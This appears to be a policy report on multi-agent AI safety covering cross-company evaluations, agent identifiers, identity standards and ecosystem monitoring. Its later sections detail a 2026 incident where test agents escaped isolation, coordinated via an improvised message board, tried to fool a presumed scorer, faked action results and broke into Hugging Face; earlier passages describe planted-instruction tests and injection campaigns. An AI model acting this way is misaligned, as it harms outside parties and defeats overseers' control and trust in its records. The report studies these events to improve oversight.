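A government institute looks like the best host for joint tests of unreleased models, and some developers already let institutes test theirs. But much of this access is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August that companies are free to ignore. Hosting is also risky. AISI's July incident involved agents tested one at a time, and a joint test would make the host responsible for several companies' agents at once.

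### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic used OpenAI's developer API to test four models that were already public: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other's tests could run. Anthropic ran no tests that required access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

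Anthropic's most labor-intensive test used an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 made to help with any request. Starting from one of 250 prompts, the auditor invented a situation and played both the user and the environment in a long conversation with an OpenAI model. The published scores average about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations on measures such as how much the OpenAI model flattered the user or helped with a crime. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests.

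Models from the two companies exchanged messages in this test, but the researchers scored only the model being audited. The auditor was a tool of the testers, with no principal whose interests it had to defend, so the test was not an interaction evaluation. In another test, a model tried to complete a harmful side task without a second model noticing. That measures how well a model can hide its actions from a monitor, but not how two agents with their own principals bargain or share work.

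OpenAI (2025) describes the other half, which tested which instructions Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obey when instructions conflict, whether they resist tricks to get round their safeguards, how often they invent facts, and whether they scheme. For one test, OpenAI reused series of messages that people had earlier written to lure particular OpenAI models into breaking their instructions. It sent these to Claude word for word, so the messages could not be adapted to Claude's answers. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions meant to provoke invented facts.

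The exchange is good evidence that competitors will test each other's models and publish unflattering results, but neither company had to reveal a secret, so it is weak evidence that they would do the same with unreleased models. It was also slow by industry standards. By the time the companies published their results on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not available during the tests.

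Bowman and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in a text format they had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, almost certainly because of this format. In a joint test, such a mistake could look like a refusal to cooperate, so the host needs a format that suits every company's model.

The two companies disagreed about how practical the exercise had been. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought standard tools would make future rounds easier, which it saw as a role for government institutes and other independent evaluators. Bowman and colleagues expect close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes much organising. They see more promise in publishing tests for anyone to use. This avoids negotiation, but outsiders can run the tests only on models they can access, which are usually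 public ones.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

The international network of safety institutes has run three joint exercises, and the third was about agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the list.

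*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how several governments shared the work of testing two models as agents, each working alone. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of private information, and were given in nine languages. The models could use simulated tools, which imitated actions such as sending money without performing them. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, while others were harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with another contact.

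A third kind of task came closest to an encounter with another agent. The user made an innocent request, but a file that the model had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A hostile agent could plant the same text, but the testers had prepared it in advance, so the model never faced an opponent that could try something else after its first attempt failed.

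The two models often failed these tests, passing only about 57 and 35 per cent of tasks even in their best languages. Two other models judged the records and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. A joint test would produce longer records with more participants, so a host that relied on such judges would probably miss some failures.

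In another part of the exercise, institutes gave two openly available models computer security problems, again one model at a time. Technical faults in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

The institutes withheld the names of the models. The host of a joint test could do the same to reassure companies, but customers would then not learn which agents work badly together.

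The network has since kept working on testing methods. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that its AI centre hosted network members and companies in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. UK AISI (2026) reports that the network has also produced a best-practice document.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its systems and operations. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to accepting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

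In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. NPR also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI say they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. None of these reported promises requires a company to test its agents together with a competitor's.

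Embedded evaluators could still make such tests easier. If one organisation placed staff at two developers, and both developers agreed, it could run their unreleased agents together without showing either company the messages. This would combine the access of a direct exchange with the secrecy of an outside host. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would probably forbid the organisation from using what it learned at one company in a test at the other, so it would need permission to do so.

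The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to relying on access alone. Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, and NPR describes the relationship as unequal, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher who co-wrote the 2025 report, told NPR that moving from one model to several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the results. She was talking about evaluation in general, but the problem would be worse in a cross-company test, because each developer can change its model, tools and instructions without telling the other.

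The two pilot exercises of 2025 tested models one at a time, and the promises of September 2026 do not commit anyone to go further. The clearest example of rivalry between different companies' agents is the vending-machine market run by Andon Labs, where models from three developers competed for customers. An outside firm can therefore run such a contest without waiting for developers to organise one.

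### The $10 million funding call

Hammond and colleagues also recommended that governments and other bodies fund research on multi-agent risks. On 11 June 2026, a group of funders invited proposals for up to $10 million of this research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the funders as Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British public funder), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

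Applicants can ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, to cover one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 grants of $300,000. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world can apply, while companies can join a project but not lead it. The funders also ask whether a proposal addresses a problem that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, a criterion that follows from the collective action argument.

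Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four research areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds, where researchers can safely study many frontier agents over long periods with realistic tools, memory and money.
- The science of agent networks, including how a group's abilities change as it grows and whether agents that are harmless alone can resist being shut down together.
- Agent infrastructure, which means testing and strengthening existing systems for identity, reputation and binding promises, and not designing replacements for them.
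- Oversight and control, including ways to detect collusion and trace a failure to the agents that caused it.

The funders give special weight to the first area because researchers cannot easily compare results in the others without realistic, repeatable test environments. They want each testbed to come with an explanation of when its results should be trusted. They also welcome work on connecting testbeds, which could help with format problems like the one Anthropic encountered.

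Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. They did not appear to have named any recipients by 7 October.

The sum is small compared with the budget of another recent programme, AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts that budget at more than £27 million, with grants to 60 projects in the first round.

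### What the money can and cannot buy

A $1 million grant would buy roughly 555,000 short runs at about $1.80 each, a cost estimated from *COLOSSEUM*, if the researchers spent none of it on salaries. That is enough to test every pair of ten models ten times, at 55,000 runs each time, but not to test every group of five even once, which would take about two million runs. Grants of this size are therefore better suited to building tests and finding out which predict real behaviour than to checking every new release.

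Better tools could also change whether companies choose to test. In the earlier invented example, testing costs each developer $3 million and brings that developer only $1 million in benefits. If a free public testbed cut the cost to $2 million, a company thinking only of itself would still skip the test. It would test only if the cost fell below $1 million. Research can therefore solve the collective action problem when testing is already cheap, but expensive tests will still need a rule, a subsidy or pressure from customers.

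The call offers researchers funding but does not promise access to unreleased models. One of its suggested topics, training smaller models to imitate frontier agents in simulations, might partly make up for this, because a company might share an imitation more willingly than the original. Someone would still have to compare the two, and an imitation that matches the original in ordinary situations may not reproduce its rare failures.

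Through the call, Google DeepMind is funding research that could expose faults in its own models, which raises a question about the research's independence. The funders consider applications together, and whichever pays for a project may attach further conditions. Having several funders makes it less likely that one company will steer the work, but researchers would be more credible if they published any conditions with their results.

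Grant holders may not use the money for lobbying or to influence legislation. A team that finds a serious failure can publish it, but cannot use its grant to campaign for mandatory testing. The terms also do not require any developer, including Google DeepMind, to run the resulting tests or delay a release because of them.

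## Identifiers that link an agent to a responsible party

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes cause harm after release, and someone then has to find out whose it was. An agent ID is a checkable credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares these IDs to aircraft tail numbers, which investigators can use to find an aircraft's maintenance records and past incidents.

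*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of agent infrastructure, the shared systems outside agents that shape how they deal with others. By analogy, road safety depends on traffic lights and number plates as well as driver training. Alan Chan and Lewis Hammond worked on both the 2024 paper and the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, so the report's support for identifiers is not an independent endorsement.

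### Instance, model and principal

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools. Many instances can run on the same model, and one principal can have many instances.

An identifier needs to distinguish the instance, the model and the principal because a problem with each requires a different response. If a hacker takes over one instance, the company running it can stop that instance and leave the rest alone. If a model keeps misreading invoices, the company must find every instance that uses it. If a principal is using agents for fraud, the police need to find that person, who could start a new instance on another model within minutes.

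Existing records only partly link an agent to a responsible party. A system card describes a model or product, and a user account identifies a customer, but neither identifies a particular instance of an agent. An internet address may change, or several people may share it.

### From issuing a credential to revoking it

The deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, would issue the ID by generating a unique string when a user starts a new session. Chan and colleagues suggest a simple format in which the first part of the string is the same for every instance of a system and the second part identifies one instance. If the underlying model changes, the first part should change too. A reloaded session keeps its old string, because earlier incidents may help explain what the agent does next. Deployers will miss some instances, for example when a user's own program combines the answers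 of two agents into a third.

The deployer or another trusted body then binds the agent to its principal by checking who the principal is, perhaps through an existing login or a bank's customer checks, and recording the link. Shops and other agents that deal with the agent don't need to see the principal's name. An intermediary can keep it and release it only to people with a legal right to it, as internet providers do with customer details in criminal investigations. The record can also name others who share responsibility, such as an employer or an insurer.

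The 2024 proposal next lists facts about the agent, starting with the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any agents that created this one or that it created. An auditor could add certificates showing which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive data. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, so certifying this would give false confidence.

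The agent sends its ID with each request, and the recipient checks that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Ordinary encrypted connections detect alteration. To prove where the ID came from, the issuer signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A copied ID still has a valid signature, so the agent must also prove that it holds its own secret key, for example by signing a random number the recipient has just generated.

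These checks do not show that the issuer is honest or that the attached information is accurate. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An ID that linked to the outdated card could still pass every technical check.

The issuer must also be able to revoke an ID, for instance when someone steals the key or the agent malfunctions. Today, a service can block an agent by cancelling its access key, but this doesn't stop the agent from using other services. With a common ID, the deployer could receive complaints from several services about the same instance and shut it down.

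Revocation works only if recipients hear about it. They can look up each ID in a current list, or issuers can make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last five minutes instead of 24 hours, a thief can use a stolen one for five minutes at most. But each agent then needs 288 renewals a day, or 288 million for a million agents, and may have to stop work if the issuer's servers fail.

### A payment that goes wrong

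Suppose a café owner asks her agent to buy 40 chairs at $150 each. The agent agrees on a price of $6,000 with a furniture maker's agent. The furniture maker's agent then starts a session with a third company's agent to collect the money, and $60,000 leaves the café's account.

Without identifiers, the café's agent probably used the owner's login, so the payment appears in the bank's records as if she had approved it herself. The furniture maker's agents all share one access key at the payments company, which can see that the furniture maker sent the request but not which agent did. With identifiers, the payment agent's ID links back to the furniture maker's agent that started the session.

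| Question | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the café owner or her agent approve the payment? | The bank sees only the owner's login | The bank sees the agent's own credential, bound to the owner |
| Which of the furniture maker's agents sent the request? | The shared key could belong to any of them | The ID picks out one instance |
| Who ran the agent that took the money? | The café may have to ask the furniture maker | The ID names the payments company |
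| Could other customers have the same problem? | Each company searches its own complaints | Companies can search for other payments by the same system |
| Where did the extra zero come from? | Investigators compare whatever logs exist | IDs show whose logs to compare, but the logs must still exist |

If the companies kept signed copies of the messages, the investigators might find that the furniture maker's agent asked for $6,000 and the payment agent charged $60,000. This would narrow the search to the payment agent, but it wouldn't show whether the agent made a mistake or someone hijacked it, or settle who is liable for repaying the café.

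Investigators could probably work out much of this without IDs by matching times, amounts and account records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this in a similar case, where a user's agent creates other agents to make scam phone calls. They claim only that IDs would save time, since police could trace the calls through internet addresses. The time saved would matter more if the payment agent were overcharging thousands of customers an hour. Chan and colleagues' cases are hypothetical, and they recommend limited experiments before any general requirement.

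### Privacy, forgery and other objections

An identifier that helps investigators can also help others track an agent's user. Even if an ID contains no name, websites could record where it appears, as they do with cookies, and learn what the user buys or reads. Leaked records could show attackers which agents handle money and which services they visit. Users who lose their anonymity may be less willing to expose wrongdoing or express unusual ideas.

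Deployers can reduce the privacy risk by showing each recipient only what it needs. A shop might learn that a real person is responsible for the agent, while only a court could get the person's name. Chan and colleagues would limit any ID requirement to settings where agents can do serious harm, such as large payments or contact with people. A deployer could also give the agent a new ID for each transaction, but then a shop could not tell that the same agent had caused trouble elsewhere, so connecting incidents across services requires giving up some privacy.

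Signatures make IDs hard to forge, but a principal can still lend a valid ID or have it stolen. The risk to their reputation will deter some people from lending. Theft is worse because the records may then point to an innocent person who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say investigators should not treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive.

Agents that people run themselves are harder to identify, because anyone can build one on a downloaded open-weight model, with no deployer to issue an ID. Services would have to require IDs. A telephone company, for example, could refuse to connect an agent without one. Honest hobbyists would then need a simple way to get an ID, and the 2024 paper suggests copying Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates to websites. Services could also admit agents without IDs but limit how much they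 can do.

A criminal's agent can avoid a demand for ID by pretending to be human. During the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent invented several people to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A rule that agents must show IDs would not have stopped those messages unless the website could tell that no people were behind them. Tests to tell people from programs are getting less reliable. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, existing bot detection mainly blocks automation and was not built to check whether a person has authorised an agent. It can therefore turn away honest agents too.

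One person can also acquire many identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues cite a man who generated music with software and created fake accounts to stream it, defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars. Agent IDs alone would not prevent this, since each of his agents could have its own. Binding those IDs to a principal would let Spotify count one person instead of thousands of listeners. A fraudster with stolen identities or several shell companies could still evade this check.

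The registry also gives its operator power that can be misused. If services accept only IDs listed in the registry, the operator can shut a rival's agents out of the market, and a government could press the operator to reveal users or revoke a critic's credentials. Certifiers can be unreliable too. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and Edelman (2009) found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

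Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and rules that make them disclose how they work. Having several issuers would also limit each one's power. But if a service accepts IDs from all of them, attackers can go to the least careful issuer, so someone still has to decide which issuers to trust. That decision is as much political as technical, and the researchers deliberately leave it aside in their 2024 paper.

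### Why accountability tools lag behind communication protocols

If the collective action argument in the 2025 report is right, companies will build communication protocols for agents sooner than tools for accountability. A deployer that uses identifiers pays to issue and protect them and may make itself easier to sue, while much of the benefit goes to victims, investigators and other companies.

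The first company to adopt a common ID for agents may also gain little from it. Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are useful only if others can recognise them. The first adopter may pay the full cost of an ID that no shop asks for. By contrast, a company can benefit from a tool that lets staff stop an agent, or one that undoes an agent's mistakes, even if no other company has them.

Large services could change this by refusing agents without IDs. Suppose a deployer earns V dollars a year through services its agents use, and a share s of this comes from services that require IDs. If IDs cost C dollars a year, including the cost of extra legal claims, the deployer gains by adopting them when

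s × V > C

If V is $10 million and C is $1 million, IDs pay for themselves once services that require them account for more than 10 per cent of the earnings. A few banks and marketplaces requiring IDs might be enough, without a law covering every agent. Secure web connections became normal in a similar way. Web browsers warned users about sites that lacked them, though no central authority enforced their use.

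NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes a pattern that roughly fits the prediction. Many software suppliers are building registries and credentials for agents within a company, which help that company control its own staff and systems. Progress is slower for agents that consumers send to outside businesses. Weak incentives may explain the difference, but so may the fact that a company can control its own agents more easily than a stranger's.

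### What current protocols check

Agents already use protocols that check credentials, but mostly to decide whether an agent may use a particular service. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP relies on two older standards, OAuth for permissions and OpenID Connect for logins.

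With OAuth, a user can let an agent read a calendar without giving it a password. The calendar service receives a token, a piece of data that shows what the agent may do, and checks that the token is valid and covers the request. The token does not show which model the agent runs on or whether anyone has tested it. Chan and colleagues add that an OAuth token is specific to one service, so it cannot connect an agent's actions at several companies or link an agent to others it created. In the chair purchase, every token could be valid even if nobody had a record of the whole chain.

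Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that companies often leave them in unprotected files and logs, where a thief or another agent could find them. An existing OAuth extension makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Some users instead share their own passwords with their agents, which makes the agents' actions look like the users' own.

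Newer specifications deal with chains of agents. One, called Transaction Tokens, would carry details of the original permission from step to step and help ensure that each agent passes on no more authority than it received. If the café owner's limit of $6,000 had travelled with the task, the bank could have refused the $60,000 charge, which would have been better than tracing it afterwards. NIST describes this work as still developing.

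Companies are also offering their own identity systems. Outshift by Cisco has announced a first release of AGNTCY Agent Identity, which assigns, checks and manages agents' credentials, including when one agent passes work to another. The supplier's announcement is not evidence that the system is widely used. Separate systems will help with incidents across companies only if they accept one another's credentials.

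### The American standards initiative

In February 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative does not require companies to identify their agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST and CAISI frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers ask for.

The same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The NCCoE sought public comment until 2 April on basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether it should last for one task or longer. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry standards group, responded to a separate CAISI request for information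 about securing AI agents. It warned of a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

The draft concentrates on agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, since an organisation can give its own agents credentials and see what they do. But external agents matter most for multi-agent risk. To the café, the furniture maker's agent and the payment agent are both external.

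The project has since widened. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover both consumer and business uses and draw on more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. Each agent should also leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The principles are close to what Chan's two papers proposed, but they focus more on controlling access than on telling strangers about an agent's model or past incidents.

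The project's current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in software development, where agents might write or release code. The centre has not yet published the project's final product, a practice guide with worked examples.

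Other work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These guidelines also apply to ordinary online accounts. The Coalition for Secure AI first published its industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. The table separates the standards and guidance that companies can use now from unfinished work.

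| Work | Status in late 2026 | Use for agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Published standards | Permissions and logins, usually for one service at a time |
| SPIFFE | Existing framework | Cryptographic identities for programs, mainly within organisations |
| NIST guidelines on tokens | Final, September 2026 | Protection against stolen or forged tokens |
| Coalition for Secure AI guidance | Version 1.0, March 2026 | Industry advice on managing agents' identities and access |
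| OAuth 2.1 | Draft, which MCP already follows | Updated rules for permissions |
| Transaction Tokens | In development | Limits on authority as agents pass work along |
| FIDO Alliance work on agent credentials | Early stage | Credentials that bind a consumer's agent to its user |
| NIST concept paper | Draft, February 2026 | Scope and questions for the NCCoE project |
| NIST's ten principles | Published as a blog post, October 2026 | Goals for the design of agent identity systems |
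| NCCoE demonstrations and practice guide | Planned | Tested examples for organisations to copy |

According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. A company can already give each of its agents a separate, short-lived credential and record who launched the agent, but it cannot yet rely on another company's agent having an ID that both companies recognise.

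## Monitoring groups of agents after release

Ecosystem monitoring means observing many deployed agents and the links between them to find harms that the agents cause together, which a person checking each agent separately may miss. Agent IDs don't replace this monitoring, because they help investigators only after someone has noticed a problem.

### Signals in the links between agents

Suppose 400 shops each have an agent that orders stock from wholesalers. One agent passes on a false message that a large wholesaler has gone bankrupt. Other agents cancel their orders and warn the agents they trade with. Each cancellation is a sensible reaction to the news, so a shopkeeper who read one agent's log would see nothing wrong.

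Someone who could see the whole group might start by mapping which agents message each other. The map could show that most warnings trace back to one agent, or that agents with no shared business have started exchanging messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking agents' interactions and transactions to find possible routes for collusion and agents that many others depend on. This takes far more work than checking agents one by one, because n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 79,800 for the 400 shops' agents.

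The observer could also follow the false message itself. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, who wrote the 2026 report on multi-agent systems for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describe a security technique called taint tracing, in which software gives each piece of data a label that records its origin and follows it from agent to agent. The observer could trace the labels back to the source, or trace them forward to find how many other agents each affected agent passes the message to, on average. The message keeps spreading if that average stays above one and dies out if it stays below one. The label has to travel separately from the text, because agents reword what they pass on and a search for the original wording would miss many copies.

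Correlated behaviour can stand out even when each action is ordinary. If each of the 400 agents has a 1 per cent chance of cancelling an order in a given hour, the observer should expect about four cancellations. If the agents act independently, the number will usually be within about two of four, and 40 would be practically impossible. Such a spike is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the agents would also cancel together if the wholesaler really were bankrupt. For some harms, correlated behaviour may be the only evidence, as when sellers' agents learn to keep prices high by watching each other's prices, without exchanging messages.

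Sudden changes in volume are the easiest signal to measure because this only requires counting. Gradual failures are harder to spot. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends logging lost messages, conflicting instructions and handoffs that time out, since coordination can gradually worsen even when each agent behaves as before. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, adds other slow patterns. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, these include agents that learn from each other's output until its quality declines, and groups that keep reinforcing the same limited information. The researchers drew on published work and on scenarios they wrote about power grids and welfare systems. Their study is useful as a list of patterns to look for, but it doesn't show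 how common they are.

Recording this kind of data adds fairly little overhead on a small scale. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that records what agents do on a computer and links it to the instructions they received. The tool captured 3,153 events from a team of six programming agents. In three separate tasks, recording slowed the work by 0.4 to 4.9 per cent. The main finding about the team was that clearer roles could save time and money. The experiment therefore shows that such monitoring is practical, but not that it detects dangerous failures.

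### Developers, platforms and public bodies

What an observer can see depends on whose agents pass through its systems.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Messages, actions and often written reasoning of agents that run on its servers | Other developers' agents, and copies of its open models that other people run |
| Platform, such as an online marketplace | Offers, payments and messages on the platform, whichever model each agent uses | The agents' reasoning, and what they do elsewhere |
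| Public body | Patterns across companies, if the companies supply data | Anything that companies do not record or share |

In the bankruptcy example, 150 of the 400 agents might run on one developer's model. The developer could read those agents' reasoning and find the false message, but if the message began with another company's agent, the developer could trace it no further than that agent. The marketplace would see all 400 agents cancel but would not know why. A public body with data from several marketplaces could see whether the rumour had spread from one to another.

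Platforms have an advantage in monitoring agents because they can set conditions for joining. The Gradient Institute researchers suggest that platforms require members to share their monitoring data, since sellers profit when their agents collude and have little reason to report it. On the open internet, there is by default no intermediary between agents, so there is no natural place to monitor them from and nobody is responsible for doing so.

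Outsiders can still learn something about groups of agents that communicate in public. The Gradient Institute researchers cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to obey, including the same text posted 60 times by one account. A company whose agent read these posts might notice only a strange request or an unexplained connection, while a researcher reading the whole site could see that they were part of a campaign. The count does not show how many agents obeyed, because the companies that run the agents hold that evidence.

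### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents acting as an unplanned group occurred while a developer was still testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses when some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* both appeared on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second after spending six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200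 of them found and used a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents therefore had the same problem at the same time, and they began looking together for ways to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator.

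Agents also told one another, mistakenly, that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the group put much of its effort into learning how to fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's account, that the agents carried out the attack to find answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' messages, later concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked.

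On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. OpenAI did not notice for another eight days, although its staff had seen earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board during training |
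| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are using the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down a shared system, and staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after rebuilding the system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
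| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. Some staff did know, so better monitoring would not have been enough without a rule about whom to tell.

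The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the intruder's actions on its systems, and OpenAI could see what its agents were doing. They linked the two when OpenAI found stolen login credentials and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its investigation.

### How investigators reconstructed the group

Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

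To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. A small amount of communication took place elsewhere.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own actions, though the investigators found only small and obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI was referring to different attempts or keeps a separate set of logs. Either way, a monitoring system needs a copy of the record that agents cannot write to.

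The investigators could not read so much material. They used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often accepted agents' own views of what they were doing. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Anyone who uses AI to monitor large groups of agents will face the same problem.

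### Could monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so any message between them was a sign of trouble. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. That is about 22 each, which might not stand out in one agent's log. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were posting messages about two and a half days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. A map of contacts could also have revealed the coordinator and the hundreds of agents that turned to the same outside target on 11 July.

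But a monitor that covered only OpenAI's official tool for communication between agents would have missed the messages, because the agents left them in a system built for another purpose. Counting messages would not always be enough either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly steady while the rate of serious cases had risen sharply.

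OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and its report does not include the number of false alarms the monitor raises. The monitor works mainly by reading each agent's reasoning and actions. Agents wrote quite openly in their reasoning about finding one another, so a good check on single agents might have caught this group. The incident therefore gives less support to group-level monitoring than its size suggests. The combined records added information about how many agents were involved, how they divided the work and why they attacked Hugging Face.

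The case is also weak evidence about a market in which many companies' agents interact. All the agents belonged to one developer, most ran on a single model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI also controlled the systems where the agents ran and could collect their transcripts. In a market, no company would have all the records, and contact between agents would be normal.

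### Ten harmful interactions in a million

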